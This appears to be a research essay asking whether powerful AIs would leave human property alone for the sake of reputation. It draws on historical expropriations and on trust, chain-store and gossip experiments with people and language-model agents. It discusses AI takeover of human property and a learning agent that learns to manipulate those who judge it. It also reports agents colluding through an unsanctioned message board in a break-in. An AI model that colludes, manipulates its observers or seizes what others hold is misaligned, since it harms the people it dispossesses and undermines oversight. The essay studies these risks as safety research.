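In December 1972, Amin announced that the government would also take over British-owned companies and tea estates. A shopkeeper who had received his shop as a political favour could lose it the same way, so he had reason to sell the stock and not replace it. Of these cases, Uganda gives Assadi the most support. In the 1990s, a later government seeking foreign investment returned many properties to their former owners, which suggests that the expulsion had damaged the country's reputation among investors.

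But the victims were also some of the most productive people in the country. Factories would have closed when their managers left even if everyone else had felt secure, and we can't tell from the figures how much of the damage came from that and how much from lost confidence. Taking shares from people who only lived on the dividends would not have removed any managers. Like War Communism in Russia, the case shows the danger of robbing people who work. It also shows that a ruler may go ahead even when the damage is enormous, because he doesn't foresee it or because others will bear most of it.

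### How AIs would differ from conquerors

Conquerors have often left existing owners in place and have rarely taken everything. On AXRP, Assadi described how Yelü Chucai persuaded the Mongols to tax the Chinese instead of carrying out a plan to kill them and turn their country into pasture. The Spanish made the Aztec royal family part of their nobility because that made Mexico easier to run. The royal house of Hyderabad kept its lands throughout British rule in India and lost them only in 1948, after the British had left. But in each of these cases, a small number of conquerors ruled a huge population and depended on it for work, taxes and order. An AI that could copy itself would not be short of workers or officials, so its position would be closer to that of the Tasmanian colonists, who had convicts to work for them.

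The strong parties were also divided. Tribes around the Great Lakes dealt successively with the French, the British and the Americans. As long as neither the tribes nor the whites could get their way by force, they had to accommodate each other. Kades quotes the historian Richard White's conclusion that this ended when the tribes lost the power to make whites compromise. Rivalry among AIs might give humans a similar period of safety. That period could be much shorter, because settlers took generations to outnumber the tribes, while AIs can multiply as fast as people build computers for them.

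Strong powers were also made up of humans, whose moral feelings sometimes restrained them regardless of reputation. The Indian Removal Act passed the House of Representatives by only 102 votes to 97, after many Americans campaigned against it on moral grounds. AIs trained on human writing might share such feelings, but the argument that they should respect property out of self-interest is meant to hold even if they don't.

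One difference favours Assadi. AIs would start out owning property under the same law as humans, whereas the settlers in America and Tasmania never held theirs under the law of the people they dispossessed. Uganda's Asians did live under the same law as those who robbed them, but they were not idle owners. The English monasteries may be a closer parallel, since they owned great estates and many people at the time considered them useless. Between 1536 and 1540, Henry VIII's government closed some 800 religious houses and took their land. It gave many of the monks pensions and sold much of the land to nobles and gentry. When Mary I restored Catholicism in the 1550s, the new owners made sure they kept the land.

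## Experiments: do people and AI agents act on reputation?

Historical cases differ in too many ways to show how much reputation contributed to the outcome. In a laboratory, experimenters can set the payoffs, decide who sees what, and hide each player's type from the others.

### Loans that the borrower could keep

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, had people play a version of the trust game. A borrower meets eight lenders in turn. Each lender sees what the borrower did before and decides whether to make a loan, which the borrower then repays or keeps. Camerer, Ho and Chong, in *Behavioural Game Theory*, give the payoffs:

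| What happens | Lender | Ordinary borrower | Honest borrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loan | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Loan, borrower repays | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Loan, borrower defaults | −100 | 150 | 0 |

The experimenters gave a few borrowers the honest type's payoffs, which make repaying the better choice. Lenders knew how common these borrowers were but couldn't tell whether they faced one.

A lender gains by lending when 40R − 100(1 − R) is above 10, where R is the chance of repayment. This means R must be above 11/14, or about 0.79. By the reasoning used for the trust game, the first of eight lenders should lend only if the probability of an honest borrower is above (11/14)⁸, or about 0.15, and below that nobody should lend. If the probability is high enough for lending to start, ordinary borrowers should repay at first and then default with increasing probability towards the end.

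After people had played the eight-round game many times, borrowers rarely defaulted in the early rounds but usually defaulted on any loan they got in rounds 7 and 8. Lenders learned to lend nearly every time in the early rounds and rarely in the late ones. Both patterns grew stronger as people gained experience.

Ordinary borrowers still repaid more often, and until later in the game, than the theory predicts. Camerer and Weigelt calculated that this would be rational if lenders thought there was a 17% chance that a borrower would prefer to repay, on top of the chance the experimenters had created. They called this added belief a "homemade" prior because people brought it from outside the laboratory.

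A homemade prior can explain surplus honesty after the fact, so a stricter test is to change the payoffs and see whether play changes as the theory predicts. Counterintuitively, the theory predicts that near the end, lenders will lend less often to borrowers who have less to gain by cheating them. This is because lenders should randomise just enough to leave an ordinary borrower indifferent between repaying and defaulting. Repaying now earns the borrower 90 less than defaulting, but another loan to default on is worth 140 more than no loan, so the next lender should lend with probability 90/140, or 0.64. If the payoff from defaulting fell by 50, to 100, that probability would fall to 40/90, or 0.44.

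Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, got much the same results as Camerer and Weigelt when they used the same payoffs. When they changed the borrowers' payoffs, people responded systematically, but not in the direction the theory predicts. Homemade priors couldn't explain this, and the prior they estimated from their own data was inconsistent with Camerer and Weigelt's estimate.

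People evidently act on reputation without solving Kreps and Wilson's equations. Camerer, Ho and Chong suggest that lenders learn from experience whether lending pays, and that some borrowers understand this and "teach" them to lend by repaying. *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information* (2005) fitted such a model to 28 sessions of trust and entry games, and it did much better than the standard equilibrium models. The model's estimates imply that most of the long-lived players were sophisticated enough to teach, and that the short-lived players became more sophisticated with experience.

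This is not very reassuring for weaker parties. A lender who relies on past results is easier to exploit than one who considers what the borrower would gain by repaying. The lenders in these experiments learned when to stop lending by seeing many borrowers default. People dealing with an AI that could take everything they own could not learn this way, because they might have nothing left after its first default.

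### Price wars in the laboratory

Selten had only an informal impression that most people would fight early entrants in his chain-store game. *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing* (Jung, Kagel and Levin, 1994) tested this with a monopolist who faced eight entrants in turn. Ordinary monopolists often fought all the early entrants, although they would have earned more in each of those rounds by giving in. They did this even in sessions where the experimenters had not created any monopolists committed to fighting, so any fear of meeting one had to come from the participants themselves. But the results also contradicted several of Kreps and Wilson's more detailed predictions.

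In *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, Tingley and Walter (2011) used the same payoffs to test whether people fight more when more entrants are still to come. Some participants played with four entrants and others with eight. An ordinary monopolist earned 300 if an entrant stayed out, 160 by giving in and 70 by fighting, and entrants knew that one monopolist in three was committed to fighting. With eight entrants, an ordinary monopolist should always fight if any of the first three enter, so those three should stay out. With four, it should sometimes give in from the start, and about 36% of entrants should enter as long as it hasn't yet given in.

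The number of entrants made much less difference than this. More than 80% of first entrants came in when there were four entrants, and most did when there were eight. Most ordinary monopolists gave in to the first entrant in both versions, and those facing eight entrants were 24 percentage points less likely to fight the first one than those facing four. After that, monopolists fought more, and from the third round on, those who had never given in tended to keep entrants out. They kept fighting until the second-to-last round, well after it had stopped being worthwhile.

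When Tingley and Walter ran the game with a single entrant, ordinary monopolists chose to fight only 8% of the time, so participants were not fighting for the sake of it. Entrants were significantly more likely to challenge a monopolist who had backed down before.

Each participant played the whole sequence four times. Monopolists learned to fight the first entrant more often, but even at the end about half of those with eight entrants gave in. They learned less about the final rounds, perhaps because mistakes there lost them few points. Some gave in every time and explained afterwards that taking 160 points in each round would earn the most. Others understood the incentive exactly. One advised fighting until the last round, when "no one's going to see the results of your action".

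Some of the trust in these experiments lasted only because people calculate imperfectly or dislike cheating. Borrowers kept repaying past the point where it served their own interests. An AI that calculated better and did not dislike cheating would presumably default closer to that point.

### Old partners and new ones

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran similar experiments on AI agents. It tested five language models released in 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash, which it tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The study told each model to maximise its own points and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

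The models played four games. The first was the prisoner's dilemma. In the second, three players each decide whether to contribute to a common pool. In the third, the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price, and each gains by slightly undercutting the other. In the fourth, a trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. If the investor invests and the other player shares, both get 10. If the other player keeps everything, it gets 20 and the investor gets nothing.

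In single encounters, the newer models nearly always defected. Only GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the common-pool game, where it contributed about a fifth of the time. Tewolde and colleagues then added arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. In the table, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switched to the models earning the most.

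| Arrangement | How it works | Average payoff | After switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | a single encounter | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | the same partner every round | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | a new partner each round, whose recent actions are visible | 0.32 | not measured |
| Extended reputation | the same, plus the records of the partner's earlier partners | 0.23 | not measured |
| Mediation | players may let a mediator with a published plan act for them | 0.70 | 1.00 |
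| Contracts | players agree on binding payments that depend on what each does | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Under repetition and reputation, the chance of another round was 0.8, and players saw the last three rounds. In theory, every arrangement in the table except the single encounter can sustain full cooperation with these settings. But the models did far worse when they had to judge a new partner by its record than when they kept the same partner.

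How the models treated one another's records explains much of this. They defected 80–100% of the time against a partner who had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. An agent therefore had reason to avoid a bad record but little to gain from a good one. In the basic condition, this lowers c, the payoff from honouring, towards d, the punishment payoff.

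Tewolde and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 classify the reasons the models gave for their choices. In games with reputation, 58% of the explanations mentioned uncertainty about what others intended. The models sometimes cited returning a favour when partners stayed the same, but not when they changed. People may differ. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues which suggests that people give more to someone who has helped a third party than to someone who has helped them directly. The models cooperated slightly less when they could also see how a partner's earlier partners had behaved.

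In another test using the prisoner's dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues set the chance of another round at 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 and found that reputation worked better when the chance was lower. The theory suggests the opposite, because a player with fewer rounds ahead has less to lose from a bad record. The payoffs were 2 for mutual cooperation, 3 for betraying a cooperator and 1 for mutual defection, so cooperation could be an equilibrium if the chance of another round was at least (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or 0.5. All three settings met that threshold, but this doesn't explain why cooperation was most common at the lowest.

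Shorter games may have looked more cooperative because the models were kindest to partners without a record, even if no model took the future into account. Nobody has a record in the first round, and that round makes up a larger part of a short game. A game lasts ten rounds on average when the chance of another round is 0.9, and just over three when it is 0.7. Reputation also worked better when the models saw fewer past rounds, perhaps because they handle long histories badly. When partners stayed the same, neither the chance of another round nor the number of past rounds shown made a difference. The models apparently did not weigh future losses as the basic condition assumes.

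The better results for contracts and mediation fit Salib's view that reputation needs law as a foundation. But both arrangements depend on something that players can't override, and an AI without peers could override a court. Contracts also raised the total payoff without dividing it evenly. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56 and was sometimes too generous.

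The near-perfect scores in the last column are averages for the population that remained after users had abandoned the less successful models. Against that population, GPT-4o would have scored only 0.25 under mediation and 0.37 under contracts. It often chose at random to "stay unpredictable", even when it had worked out which action was better. A society of AIs can therefore cooperate almost perfectly while an agent that can't follow the society's rules does badly.

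### Gossip

Reputation worked much better in an experiment where agents could talk about one another. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a donation game. In each round, a donor can accept a loss to give a recipient a larger benefit. Both agents then switch roles and move on to new partners. No pair meets twice, so an agent can never return a donor's help. Only the donor and recipient see what the donor did, but the recipient can post a public message about it in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism.

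If donors help only those who have never refused to help, a donor who refuses saves the cost now but loses the benefit in the next round, when it is the recipient. Helping is therefore worthwhile if the discount factor is at least the cost divided by the benefit, for example 0.2 with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5. Zhu and colleagues set the discount factor at 0.99 in their main tests. The table shows how often agents donated in a game without a known end.

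| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |

The last four, which Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models, followed the incentives closely. They never donated without gossip, when no one else could learn what they had done. If the game had a known last round, they mostly refused even with gossip, as backward induction implies. They also donated more as the discount factor rose, and cited it when explaining their choices. Some of the chat models kept donating in games with a known end, when a selfish agent should not. Each agent made only four decisions as a donor, so the experiment shows how agents respond to the prospect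 of an endless game, not whether they would keep cooperating through one.

When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that never donated and never posted, the other agents helped it less and less as reports of its behaviour spread. In another test, two agents never donated, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most of the models, the regular agents still earned more than these two because the regular agents compared the messages with their own experience.

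Gossip worked partly because of its content. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had agreed which number meant "good", and several models did worse even then. These agents seem to have needed the kind of shared classification scheme that Hadfield, a co-author of the study, had described with Weingast.

CoopEval and the gossip study differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why reputation succeeded in one and did poorly in the other. CoopEval mixed six models and gave them only records of past actions. In the gossip study, Zhu and colleagues reported results one model at a time, let agents explain their judgements, and gave future payoffs more weight.

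The donation game also makes it unusually easy for reputation to work. An agent that refuses to help a cheat keeps what it would have donated, so unlike Aumann's Colin, it has an immediate reason to punish. Every agent needs the others' donations as much as they need its own. An agent that could take what it wanted would not care whether the others refused to give.

### Agents that learn by trial and error

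The language models could read a description of the game and reason about their reputations. Agents that learn only from rewards find this harder. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a single learner in a population that already followed fixed rules about reputation. The reward for helping someone is indirect. The recipient judges the act, the judgement changes the learner's reputation, and a later partner then treats the learner better or worse. Agents trained with several standard methods never learned this connection. In every setting where the right response depended on the partner, they ended up treating all partners the same way.

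A learner using Lin and colleagues' own method models the other agents from their public behaviour and works out how its actions will affect their later choices. It reached 99% of the payoff from full cooperation. It also learned what to report about other agents to influence how they would treat it. Ordinary training might therefore produce an AI that ignores its reputation, while an AI that can model its observers may learn to protect its reputation and, by the same means, to manipulate those who judge it.

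Developers could instead make reputation part of what an agent wants. Wu (2026) did this in *Gossip Agents* with learning agents in a game called Harvest, where agents gather apples that stop growing back in any area picked clean. Agents can also fire a beam that temporarily removes another agent from play. In earlier work, agents first stripped the field, then learned to use the beam to remove competitors. In Wu's version, each agent's reward depended partly on its reputation, and agents shared their opinions of one another. As opinions spread, the agents became more peaceful and gathered more apples. But these agents valued a good reputation for its own sake, so the result is weak evidence about how an agent would act if it valued reputation only for what it brings.

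### When one agent can take without asking

None of these experiments with AI agents tests the case that matters most here, in which one agent is much stronger than the rest and can seize what they hold. The trust game in CoopEval comes closest, but the weaker party can protect itself by not investing. In Harvest, any agent can use a beam to shut out another, but all agents have the same beam. Cason and Mui's experiment included a ruler who could take without permission, but the players were people.

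The experiments also provide little evidence on whether robbing outsiders would alarm an AI's peers. The models in CoopEval reacted strongly when a partner had defected against someone else, but the victim was another player of equal standing. Greenblatt (2026), summarising findings by the evaluator METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The agents cooperated in harming an outsider, but copies of one model on a shared task would have little reason to fear one another, even if they harmed outsiders.

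Researchers could test this with existing models. One agent could rob a weak agent while several strong agents watched, and the strong agents would choose whether to trade with the robber or protect themselves against it. The increase in their caution after a robbery would give a rough estimate of k, the probability that robbing the weak breaks the norm that protects the strong. Researchers could also vary the robber's stated reason, to see whether the strong agents are more cautious when the robber says it chose the victim for being useless than when it says it chose the victim for belonging to a group the strong agents could never join.
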